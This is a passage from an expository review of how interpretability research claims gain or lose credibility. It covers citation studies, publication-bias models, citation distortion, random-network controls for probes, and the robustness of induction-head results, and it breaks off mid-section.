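Suppose listed papers went from 4 citations a month to 10, while their matches went from 4 to 8. Citations grew by a factor of 2.5 for the listed papers and 2 for the matches, so the estimated effect of being listed is a 25% increase in monthly citations.

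The result would be more convincing if papers in the top tier gained more citations than those in the bottom tier, and if *Zoom In*, which Nanda dropped in 2024, was cited less afterwards relative to similar papers. The most useful evidence would be a larger effect among people publishing their first interpretability paper than among experienced researchers, who already knew the literature and had less need of a list.

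If interpretability citations vary as much as those in the Wikipedia trial, a simple comparison of the 41 works in the 2024 list with 41 others would be too small to distinguish an effect below about 70% from chance. Adjusting for earlier citations, which explained about nine tenths of the variation in the chemistry data, could lower that threshold to around 20%. But the 2024 list leans heavily towards recent work, which had little citation history to adjust for. The 2022 list has the same problem with *Toy Models*, which came out only weeks before it.

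Even a much larger sample wouldn't remove the main source of bias, which is that Nanda knows the field well enough to anticipate which papers will be cited. If two papers each had five citations in October 2022, and Nanda had heard that three teams were building on one of them, he might put that one on the list. A year later it could have many more citations than the other, even if the list had no effect. Matching papers on past citations can't correct for this, because those counts don't include the work Nanda knew was under way. He also supervised people who went on to write some of the citing papers, and recommended work in talks and tutorials, so if his advice did increase citations, the list might not be the reason.

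The arXiv data suggest how large this bias could be. Astrophysics papers whose authors tried to get to the top of the list had a median of 20 citations, against 9 for those whose authors didn't. The better position explains some of that gap, but landing in the top three by accident raised the median only from 9 to 12. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from authors knowing which of their papers were good. If Nanda can judge other people's papers half as well, his skill at picking them could easily account for more citations than their appearance on his list.

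Timing also complicates the comparison. ChatGPT came out the month after the first list, and interest in language models then grew enormously. If listed papers were more often about language models than their matches were, they would have gained more citations even without any effect from the list.

A better comparison group would be papers that Nanda left out for reasons unrelated to their quality. The three that a commenter suggested in 2022 might qualify, since Nanda hadn't read them closely. The long gap after the mid-2024 version also resembles the newspaper strike. If Nanda had kept a dated record of what he would have added, those papers would show how well his choices do without appearing on a list. A record written now would be less useful because he already knows which papers did well.

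The cleanest solution is a lottery. When Nanda next updates the list, he could write down the papers he considers borderline, include a random half of them in the "Bonus" section, and later compare how often the two halves are cited. Readers would lose little, since he would have no strong preference among these papers. One list probably wouldn't have enough borderline papers to give a clear answer, but BlueDot Impact and MAIA could do the same with their optional readings.

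## What does the citation record of interpretability show?

A lottery could show whether Nanda's list brings papers more citations, but not how researchers used the papers they cited. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence about this in *From Insights to Actions*. They examined whether interpretability affects the rest of NLP, because critics complain that it gives little help to people who build models. They built a large citation graph and surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability.

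### A graph of 185,384 papers

Mosbach and colleagues started with the 9,248 papers published at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences, between 2018 and 2023. They used Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, to add the papers that these cite and the papers that cite them, for a total of 185,384 papers joined by 786,376 citations. They defined "interpretability and analysis" broadly, as any work that aims to better understand how NLP models behave or work internally. The two conferences published 477 such papers, and the yearly number rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023.

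Citation totals are a poor way to compare research areas, because a few papers can account for most of the citations. Mosbach and colleagues therefore used the Citation Success Index, which is the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random one from another group published in the same year. Suppose three interpretability papers have 2, 6 and 300 citations, and three translation papers have 1, 5 and 8. The interpretability average is 22 times as high, almost entirely because of one paper. But the interpretability paper has more citations in only six of the nine pairings, so the index is 67%. It would still be 67% if the most cited paper had 9 citations instead of 300.

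For papers from 2023, the index against machine translation was 57.1%, so a random interpretability paper had more citations than a random machine translation paper about four times in seven. Only papers on ethics and on large language models did better than interpretability that year. The lead is modest and reflects early attention. Mosbach and colleagues first released the figure in June 2024, less than a year after ACL 2023 and about six months after EMNLP 2023, when few people would have had time to test the papers' findings.

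Mosbach and colleagues also found that most citations to interpretability papers come from other areas. They had to infer the topics of papers from other venues, using a classifier based on titles and abstracts. On 556 papers that two of them had labelled by hand, the classifier never labelled another kind of paper as interpretability, but it identified only 42% of the interpretability papers. This inflates the share of outside citations, because every interpretability paper the classifier misses is counted as coming from another area, although Mosbach and colleagues argue that the low detection rate makes their positive results conservative. If half the citations came from inside the field, the classifier would report about 21%. The outside interest is probably real, because they also checked their findings using only papers whose conference track they knew, but its size is uncertain.

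Their other measure, betweenness centrality, identifies papers that connect different parts of a literature. A paper's centrality is roughly the share of the shortest citation chains between pairs of other papers that pass through it. If a translation paper and a summarisation paper never cite each other but both cite the same study of grammar in language models, the chain between them runs through that study. The median interpretability paper scored 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to papers on large language models at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. (The values are tiny because there are so many pairs.) Centrality has a correlation of only 0.33 with citation counts, so it adds information. But a paper can connect distant topics just because authors working on each of them mention it in their introductions.

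### Mostly background

Semantic Scholar automatically labels citations as background, use of a method, or comparison of results. Mosbach and colleagues checked these labels for the most cited interpretability papers and for papers that survey respondents had named as influences. Researchers cited both groups mainly as background. For influential interpretability papers overall, use of a method was the second most common label and comparison of results the least common. Researchers cited the most popular papers from other areas of NLP mainly for their methods.

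We would expect this pattern if researchers repeat interpretability findings more often than they test them. A background citation repeats a claim, and the citing author usually loses nothing if the claim is wrong. But the most popular papers in the rest of NLP largely present datasets and models, which researchers cite because they use them, rather than findings about what models have learned. Translation researchers can also compare scores on a shared test set, which many interpretability studies don't have. And if a researcher tests an old claim by running the original method on a new model, the citation might well be labeled "methods". A fairer comparison would be with papers from another area that also report findings.

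Some of the citing papers did more than mention the work. Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers from outside interpretability that Semantic Scholar marks as highly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. About a third of them propose new methods. Some draw on an analysis of why worked examples in a prompt help a model, and others reduce bias in models and cite stereotype test sets. These are real uses, but they also show how broad the category of interpretability is, since a stereotype test measures what a model does, not how it does it.

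The papers people say influenced them differ somewhat from the most cited ones. Of the 29 papers that more than one respondent named, 34% analyse a model's internal representations and 24% involve probing. Among the 50 most cited interpretability papers, only 16% involve probing, and the most common themes are analysis in general and evaluation. The two sets differ partly because respondents could name work from anywhere, while the 50 papers all came from ACL and EMNLP.

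Nearly all respondents, 133 of 138, considered interpretability important. Most thought that progress in NLP between 2019 and 2024 would have been slower without it, though not impossible. But respondents who worked on interpretability, read more of it than of other topics, or often used its concepts rated its contribution to progress lower than other respondents did.

Mosbach and colleagues accept that insiders may be better judges, but they warn that insiders and outsiders may be judging different papers. Insiders may have the average paper in mind, while outsiders may have read mainly the famous ones. The groups could also differ in experience, in the topics they read about, or in what they mean by "progress", which the survey deliberately left undefined. The outsiders who answered were also probably friendlier to interpretability than most, since an NLP researcher who finds it useless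 has little reason to spend 12 minutes on a survey about it.

The question was also about usefulness rather than truth. Someone can believe everything they have read about induction heads and still doubt that this research helped anyone build a better model. An open-ended survey question about what the field lacks came closer to addressing reliability. About a tenth of the 42 answers mentioned the lack of agreement on trustworthy methods.

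If outsiders judge the field by its famous papers, a canon matters most for them, because they would see the best-known claims without the surrounding papers, including any that limit or contradict those claims. The survey had no question about which findings people believe, so it can't confirm this.

### What the databases leave out

Mosbach and colleagues list several gaps in their data. They started only from ACL and EMNLP papers, which excludes the specialist workshop BlackboxNLP, other NLP conferences, and the large machine learning conferences (ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML). It also excludes posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum and articles on company websites. None of the ten works that recur in the reading lists appeared at ACL or EMNLP, so none could be among the 50 most cited papers, however influential. The survey partly fills the gap, because respondents named some work of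 this kind. The graph still covers the older NLP community much better than the one that formed after 2020.

A wider search requires deciding what belongs to the field. *Unboxing the Black Box* reports that searches for "mechanistic interpretability" missed relevant papers that don't use the term, and everything on blogs and forums that databases don't index ("exclusion"). They also returned papers about mechanisms in biology, physics or engineering ("broadness"). Most results in the medical database PubMed were of this second kind, such as a study that combined machine learning with a model of brain tumours. Web of Science gave accurate results, but only 24 of them in April 2025. (Yearly figures elsewhere in the same survey add up to 35 for 2022 to 2024, so even this count isn't stable.) The search that worked best added "machine learning" to the phrase.

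Other estimates of the field's size differ widely. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts 100 mechanistic interpretability papers across three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. *Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for studying the mechanisms inside models, uses a collection of about 13,000 works. Most come from the open index OpenAlex, and the rest are blog posts that academic databases omit.

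| Source | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Unboxing the Black Box* | Web of Science results for "mechanistic interpretability", April 2025 | 24 |
| *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* | Mechanistic interpretability papers in 2025, three venues | 100 |
| Mosbach and colleagues | Interpretability and analysis papers at ACL and EMNLP, 2018–2023 | 477 |
| *Mechanist* | Papers and blog posts on mechanistic interpretability, 2026 | About 13,000 |

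These counts cover different things, so they don't contradict each other. But a paper's citation total depends on which citing documents a database holds, so it means little without the database's name and the date. Gaps in coverage could also bias judgments about whether the field corrects itself. If someone refutes a paper in a forum post, a database that doesn't index forums won't record the refutation, and the claim will look unchallenged even if everyone who works on the topic has dropped it.

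Researchers have dealt with these gaps in opposite ways. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) left out preprints, partly because they haven't been peer reviewed and partly to avoid counting papers twice. They also studied co-authorship instead of citations, which they consider a noisy sign of how researchers receive each other's ideas. For their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) searched a preprint server and Google Scholar because new work often bypasses journals. They caught more of the literature this way but didn't formally assess the quality of the studies they included.

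Even a well-defined count can mislead about whether a field is rising or falling. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of AI safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The share fell because other kinds of safety research, such as work on attacks and defences, grew faster, so it doesn't show that researchers were abandoning the subject. Citation counts also depend on who is citing. Zhang's *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* compared academic citations of NLP conference papers with citations in patents, the media and policy documents. The patterns were generally similar, but policy documents often cited work on ethics, bias and fairness, which had far fewer academic citations.

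### Reading the papers instead of counting them

Citation totals can't show whether anyone checked a result, so some researchers have coded the contents of papers instead. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, registered a plan for a "bibliometric baseline" of alignment research, which tries to keep the goals and behaviour of AI systems acceptable to people. Under the plan, two people will code each of at least 30 papers drawn at random from four areas, including mechanistic interpretability. The results so far come from a pilot in which Navaie alone coded ten papers, two of them on mechanistic interpretability.

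Each of the ten papers got a yes or no on five markers. Nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties. Four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, but neither of the two interpretability papers did. One paper met the marker for transparency, and one met the marker for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

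Navaie considers the last result the pilot's strongest signal. With ten papers, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, which Navaie thinks is low enough to show that independent verification isn't common. The same formula gives an upper limit of 66% for the two interpretability papers, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about interpretability specifically. The marker also misses most replications, because a paper can cite only those that already exist and most are done after it is published. If ten teams replicated a result the following year, the original paper would still score zero.

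Navaie separately scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles. Coders could use only the paper, its appendices and the material it linked to, and they gave the lower score when in doubt. The one interpretability paper, *A Mathematical Framework*, scored 0 for full reporting, adversarial testing and uncertainty accounting, and 1 for the other five. A 1 for independent verification means strong internal checks but no documented replication by anyone else. Navaie writes that this principle scored near zero in every area, but the published averages are between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four areas.

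Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, show how hard such coding can be. They looked in ten hand-picked papers for the conditions that must hold before an experiment supports a causal claim, and found no section devoted to them. With activation patching, for example, one condition is that the patch doesn't activate a parallel route through the network that is normally idle.

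Two people then independently coded a sample of 30 papers. They agreed 80% of the time about what kind of claim an abstract made, but only 57% of the time about whether the paper disclosed its assumptions. Corrected for chance, the second figure is 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that the papers are unclear, but the coding rules may also have been unclear. Lin and Liu also report that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section on assumptions, but the coders worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen such a section.

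### Coding what each citation does

A more direct approach is to code how authors use a piece of work when they refer to it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) does something similar for an idea, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Of 276 interpretability papers, 20 treat the chain of thought as the explanation itself and 81 use it as one component of a method. A count of papers that mention the term would lump these together with papers that only discuss it. A language model sorted the papers using excerpts, with instructions to support its decisions with exact quotations and to choose the most cautious option when the excerpts were inconclusive.

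The obvious categories for citations are supporting, disputing and merely mentioning, much like those Liu and colleagues used to compare human and AI-written citations. But one label per citation isn't enough. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply to Jain and Wallace on attention would count as disputing, even though it confirmed some of their results. A coder would therefore also need to record which claim a citation concerns and whether the citing paper adds its own evidence. Sharkey and colleagues' remark that attention patterns can mislead would then count as support for a claim, but not as another test of it.

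Suppose a paper has 400 citations. In 330 of them, the citing authors only mention it, in 55 they use its method, in 10 they support its main claim with new evidence, and in 5 they dispute it with new evidence. Only the last 15 provide much evidence about whether the claim is right. Even then, comparing 10 with 5 could mislead, because all 10 supporting teams might have rerun the same code on the same small model, while one of the 5 critics might have found a bug in that code.

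Citation dates would make this coding more useful. A record made up mostly of background citations could mean that a weak result has become entrenched, or that researchers have dropped it and now mention it only as history. Citations made after a refutation is published should help distinguish the two. Researchers will keep citing an entrenched claim as support without mentioning the problem, but if they have dropped the claim, they will cite the refutation alongside it or use only the paper's method.

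Coding a random sample of citations would be enough for this. If about 5% of citations dispute the cited claim, a sample of roughly 450 could estimate that share to within two percentage points. The coders should read the relevant parts of each citing paper, since Lin and Liu's coders had such trouble with abstracts. They would still miss people who use an idea without citing its source. In Mosbach and colleagues' survey, even the typical respondent outside interpretability sometimes used the field's concepts in their daily work. The coders would also miss anyone who failed to reproduce a result and didn't write it up.

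## How can a false or overstated claim come to be accepted?

Readers can weigh each paper they see correctly and still become confident of a false claim if those papers are a skewed selection. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. If few of the authors citing a weak result had tested it, that would explain why the mistake went unnoticed, but not why so many people believed the result in the first place.

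### Negative results that nobody publishes

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, built a mathematical model of how a community decides whether a claim is true. Researchers test the claim repeatedly, usually with different experiments, and publish all the positive results but only some of the negative ones. Readers see only the published results, and after each one they update their belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. If their belief rises above an upper threshold, such as 99.9%, they accept the claim as fact and stop testing it. If it falls below a lower threshold, such as 0.1%, they reject the claim.

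Suppose a false claim passes a test 5% of the time (the false-positive rate) and a true claim passes 80% of the time (the power). A positive result is then 16 times as likely if the claim is true (0.80/0.05), so it multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16. A negative result is 4.75 times as likely if the claim is false (0.95/0.20), so it divides those odds by 4.75. Starting from even odds, three positive papers in a row raise the odds to 4,096 to 1, which is past the 99.9% threshold.

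Now suppose the claim is false and researchers publish a fraction *ρ* of their negative results. The share of published tests that are positive is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95*ρ*).

A false claim can gain support in the literature if 5% of the experiments testing it support it by chance and researchers publish all of those but few of the rest. If they publish every negative result too, 5% of published results support the claim. If they publish one negative result in ten, the share is 0.05/0.145, or 34%. If they publish one in twenty, it is 0.05/0.0975, or 51%, so most published results support the claim even though 95% of the experiments went against it.

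Readers who knew *ρ*, the fraction of negative results that get published, could correct for it. Nissen and colleagues assume that they don't, which is realistic, since it's hard to count experiments nobody wrote up. Two negative papers then slightly outweigh one positive paper (4.75 squared is about 22.6, against 16), so readers' belief in a false claim falls on average only while fewer than about 36% of published tests are positive. If *ρ* is below about 0.09, the positive share exceeds 36%, and each new paper tends to make readers more confident of the false claim.

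Close to that line, whether readers accept a false claim depends a lot on luck. With the 99.9% threshold and even odds at the start, readers accept a false claim less than one time in a thousand if researchers publish every result. They accept it about 40% of the time if one negative result in ten is published, and about 90% of the time if one in twenty is.

Demanding more evidence helps less than one might expect. A higher threshold means readers need more papers to reach a conclusion, and over many papers luck averages out, so the drift matters more. If the drift is in the wrong direction, a higher threshold makes readers more likely to reach the wrong conclusion. Nissen and colleagues found that with less accurate tests, which had a 25% false-positive rate, stricter standards led to more false acceptances whenever researchers published fewer than about 30% of negative results.

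Publication rates this low do occur. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 38 positive trials, 37 appeared in print as positive. Of the 24 negative trials, three appeared as negative and five appeared as positive after their authors reframed them.

The 5% false-positive rate may also be too low. A researcher who tries several analyses and reports the best one has a higher rate than the paper states, but readers still multiply the odds by 16. The next table gives the share of negative results that researchers would have to publish to stop these readers from gradually becoming more confident in a false claim.

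| Actual false-positive rate, when readers assume 5% | Negative results that must appear |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 76% |
| Above 36% | Even all of them would not be enough |

In this model, readers almost always accept true claims too, so acceptance isn't a reason to doubt a claim. But when few negative results appear, acceptance no longer distinguishes true claims from false ones.

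### How citations built up a claim about a muscle disease

Publishing negative results doesn't help much if nobody cites them. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) studied a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. Greenberg traced the 675 supporting citations in the 242 English-language PubMed papers that addressed this belief.

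Four influential papers, all from one laboratory, reported data supporting the claim. Six others reported data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 of them and five or fewer in each of the rest, though a typical biopsy section contains thousands. Two more of the six came from the laboratory behind the four supportive papers.

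Greenberg describes three ways in which citation distorted this record:

- Citation bias is the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, or about 50 each. The six critical papers received about two each.
- Amplification is the growth of a belief through citations to papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all the citation paths that supported the claim, and a single review lay on 63%.
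- Invention covers several ways of creating a fact by citing. The laboratory had written that certain deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited this for the flat statement that they come first. Of 37 citations on this point, nine led to papers that didn't address it at all.

A citation path is a chain in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and so on. Paths multiply quickly. If ten papers each cite three reviews, and each review cites the same four experiments, 120 two-step paths lead from the ten papers to just four experiments. Greenberg counted 220,553 paths supporting the claim and 28 supporting the critical view. These numbers exaggerate how much more support the claim had, but they show how rarely a reader who followed the references would have found the critical data.

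Greenberg also simulated a literature in which authors who made the claim cited comparable critical papers as well. Five of the six critical papers then became authorities by the same network measure that had identified the supportive ones.

Someone who finds papers by following citations would meet a critical paper about 4% as often as a supportive one, which has much the same effect as publishing only 4% of negative results. That is below the 9% threshold in Nissen and colleagues' model, although the comparison is rough because biopsy studies don't have the model's well-defined error rates.

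Greenberg studied what people believed about the disease and did no experiments to test whether they were right. The study also covered only one claim, chosen for its importance to patients, so it can't show how common the problem is. Other researchers have found similar patterns, though. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, describes a network built from the reference lists of 51 follow-up studies. An article that questioned whether the surgery works received two citations, while authors who believed in it cited one another heavily. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies the method to figures on food and water, to find citation chains that end in a document that gives no source for the figure or doesn't mention it.

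*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) gives an example from machine learning. Batch normalization is a technique that makes networks easier to train. Its inventors attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of a network's activations during training. They never specified how to measure those changes, and some later work suggested that the explanation was wrong. Even so, another paper described internal covariate shift as a "well-known" reason why deep networks are hard to train. The technique worked whether or not the explanation was right, so people had little reason to check it. Lipton and Steinhardt admit that they have presented speculation as explanation in their own papers.

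### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Nobody knows what share of their negative results interpretability researchers publish, because no register of experiments exists to compare with the papers. One indication of selective reporting comes from interpretability research on genomic models. According to *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a position paper at ICML 2026, the vast majority of these studies use one interpretability method and report only isolated successes. This literature is separate from the one on language models, and biologists may have different reporting habits.

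False positives are easier to study, because a researcher can build a network for which the claim is certainly false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some passed the significance test by chance.

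The equivalent in interpretability is to apply a method to a network with random weights. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits have all produced plausible explanations of such networks. The simplest demonstration in *Dead Salmons* runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised copy of BERT, a Google language model. Some of the network's internal measurements correlate with whether a sentence is positive or negative, at the usual 5% significance level. A probe trained on its activations also predicts the sentiment with some success.

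The correlations come from the same error as in the salmon study, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove them. The probe is a harder case. Random layers scramble a sentence without erasing it, so the activations for "awful" still differ from those for "wonderful", and a probe can learn the difference. The probe's result correctly shows that the information is present, but it is a mistake to conclude that the network learned to represent sentiment during training.

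*Dead Salmons* proposes comparing the trained network with random copies of itself instead of with guessing. The researcher applies the same method to *B* copies that have the same architecture but random weights, and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

p = (1 + count) / (*B* + 1).

If two of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none matches.

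The paper tries this on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies each:

- For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers stood out from the random copies.
- For geography, a probe tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small model called Pythia-160m. The model's input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

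Under the stricter comparison, the claim about geography held up in a weaker form, since much of what the probe found was already in the embeddings. The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, because later layers did increasingly well relative to the random copies, and a larger test might have detected a difference.

The sentiment experiment shows how far off an assumed error rate can be. A researcher who compares a probe with guessing may assume a 5% chance of a false positive. But if random networks also beat guessing, the test will nearly always seem to confirm that training taught the network about sentiment, whether or not it did. This case belongs in the bottom row of the earlier table, where publishing every negative result wouldn't help, and there would be hardly any to publish. The controls NLP researchers developed for early probes were meant to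 catch this problem.

A comparison with random networks also can't distinguish between two explanations that both fit. *Dead Salmons* gives an example in which two components each copy the input, and the output is on if either component is on. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, so the other looks like the whole circuit. A researcher can separate these explanations by forcing one component on when the input is off and seeing the output change. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the explanations, and *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

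### How a claim loses its scope

A finding can be true of the network it came from and become false as people repeat it. Suppose researchers switch off three attention heads in GPT-2 small, and the model makes more errors in subject–verb agreement on 500 sentences built from one template. In their abstract, they write that these heads carry out agreement in GPT-2 small. A survey cites their paper for the claim that language models have dedicated heads for agreement. A lecturer then tells students that researchers know how language models handle grammar. Each version is a natural shortening of the one before, but the abstract leaves out the template, the survey leaves out the specific model, and the lecture leaves out the particular rule of grammar.

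In this example, nobody has tried the experiment on another model, so there may be no critical paper. Nobody has hidden a negative result or ignored a critical paper.

The first step often happens in the original paper. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. They used a ladder of three kinds of causal question, which they illustrate with a model that refuses harmful requests:

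1. Do certain activations go together with refusal? A probe can answer this.
2. Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? Activation patching can answer this for the prompts tested.
3. On a particular prompt where the model complied, would a different activation have made it refuse? This needs further assumptions about what else stays the same.

About half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. Papers would say that a model "encodes" something when their only evidence was a probe, or call a set of components "the circuit" without ruling out others. Some generalized findings beyond the one dataset they came from.

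"About half" is a rough figure. The main annotator was an AI model, and it judged claims by their verbs, although many interpretability researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read something. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the field's unsettled terminology and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable. Still, a newcomer who doesn't know this convention will read "encodes" in its stronger sense, and may restate the claim in words that have only that sense.

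Whether a claim about one model holds for others depends on which part of the claim people repeat. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no agreed principles for judging when a claim carries over to other models, and tests a simple case. Trott looks for attention heads that attend mainly to the token just before the current one in four sizes of the Pythia language model, with nine versions of each size trained from different random starting weights.

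The heads emerged at about the same point in training in all four model sizes, after roughly two billion tokens, though somewhat earlier and more strongly in larger models. Their location in the network varied much more. It is therefore safer to say that "models of this kind develop previous-token heads early in training" than that "the previous-token head is in layer 3". Even the safer claim has limits, since all the models had similar designs and the same training data, and Trott measured only where the heads attended, not what the models used them for.

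*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found a similar pattern in circuits. The overall algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model sizes, while the components carrying it out changed. A less detailed claim may thus apply to more models, but someone has to check which details to leave out, and the checking can be extensive. For example, Nissen and colleagues describe how biologists established that an enzyme called Dicer starts a gene-silencing process. The first evidence came from fruit flies, and other laboratories then tested parts of the claim in yeast, worms, plants, mice and humans.

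Vague scope also protects a claim from refutation. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) found that authors in both psychology and machine learning imply that their results hold beyond the setting they studied, but leave out details others would need to prove them wrong. If a paper's authors don't say which models their claim covers, a failure in another model can be treated as an exception.

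*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist on which authors would have to declare whether their main results depend on a model's behaviour generalising. Its guidance counts attributing a trait to a model as a general claim. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a tool in which a language model checks whether a written explanation of a circuit contains the required kinds of evidence. The tool could catch a missing experiment, but it could not tell whether the reported experiments were run well.

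### Cheap experiments and rewards for refutation

Interpretability researchers can check a claim much more easily than researchers who need muscle biopsies. Trott ran all 36 models on a 2022 Mac laptop and released the code. Several comparisons recommended in *Dead Salmons* require no retraining and only one pass through the network. Shared code helped Wiegreffe and Pinter reply quickly in the dispute over attention. Hullman and colleagues think machine learning researchers have a better chance than social psychologists of using new methods to fix their problems, provided they take the problems seriously.

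Refuting a well-known result can also bring a researcher recognition, as the dispute over attention did for both sides. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* appeared at ICML in 2026. Nanda suggests trying to break a well-known result as a first project.

Nissen and colleagues examined what happens if negative results get easier to publish as more people believe a claim. In this version, the fraction of negative results that appear is

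*ρ* = baseline + belief × (1 − baseline).

In one scenario, researchers normally publish 5% of their negative results, but publish about 90% when belief in a claim reaches 90%. At that level of belief, only about 5.5% of published tests of a false claim support it. Readers then tend to lose confidence until their belief falls to about 5%. If the publication rate instead stays at 5%, they accept the false claim about nine times in ten. A field that leaves most negative results unpublished can therefore still avoid serious mistakes if it publishes the ones that contradict popular claims.

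Something like this seems to have happened in evolutionary biology, where the first papers on whether more symmetrical animals mate more successfully all reported strong effects. Negative findings became more common once the idea was established, probably because journal editors had begun to find them interesting.

This protection is strongest for famous claims. Refuting a minor result in a paper with 15 citations won't earn anyone a reputation, and a survey author may still rely on that result. Publishing a refutation also may not be enough. In Greenberg's case, the critical papers were in print for 12 years or more and hardly anyone cited them.

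Experiments that are easy to run can produce errors as well as catch them. Someone who tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% false-positive rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. If they write up only the one that worked, readers who assume a 5% error rate will be badly misled. Sharing the code doesn't prevent this unless it includes the 19 failed analyses.

Nissen and colleagues also mention a possibility that their model leaves out, that researchers lose interest in a claim before accepting or rejecting it. False claims may be especially prone to this because they produce conflicting results. Some of the interpretability fads Nanda describes may have ended this way. A newcomer who later looks up such a claim may find mostly the early, positive papers.

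## Have the early circuit results held up?

Induction heads, the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, and the small network that learned modular addition are three widely taught early results that later papers have tested closely. A newcomer who keeps searching can find those papers. In each case, the original observation still looks right for the model researchers studied, but the broader claims people attached to it have held up less well.

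### How an induction head works

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described induction heads in very small transformers that had two layers of attention and nothing else. Suppose a text mentions "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs Durs". The model splits the surname into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". If "urs" is A and "ley" is B, the text has the form A B ... A, and the obvious next token is B. Two attention heads produce this prediction together:

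1. A head in the first layer copies information from each token to the one after it, so the position of "ley" now also holds the information that "urs" came just before.
2. At the second "urs", a head in the second layer attends to the earlier position that holds this information. It copies the token it finds there, "ley", and so raises the probability that "ley" comes next.

An induction head predicts that B will follow A if B followed A earlier in the text. This works for any A and B, including random tokens the model has never seen together, so the head can't be relying on a memorised table of common phrases. It also needs two layers, because the induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer.

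Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for induction heads in 34 transformers (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They defined these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token the previous time, and makes the model more likely to predict it. Every model with more than one layer developed heads that did this.

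The existence of induction heads is about as secure as any result in the field. Anyone can test a new model for them in minutes, and *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that several other kinds of head also emerge at similar points in training across Pythia models of different sizes. But the test only measures behaviour, so it doesn't show how a head produces that behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 sometimes uses another mechanism, in which the earlier head passes on the position of the previous "urs" and the induction head attends one position later.

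### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues also proposed the much bigger idea that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in the prompt to improve its predictions, without any change to its weights. They measured it as the difference in loss (prediction error) between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text.

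In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 grew abruptly early in training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same short window. One-layer models showed neither the abrupt growth nor induction heads.

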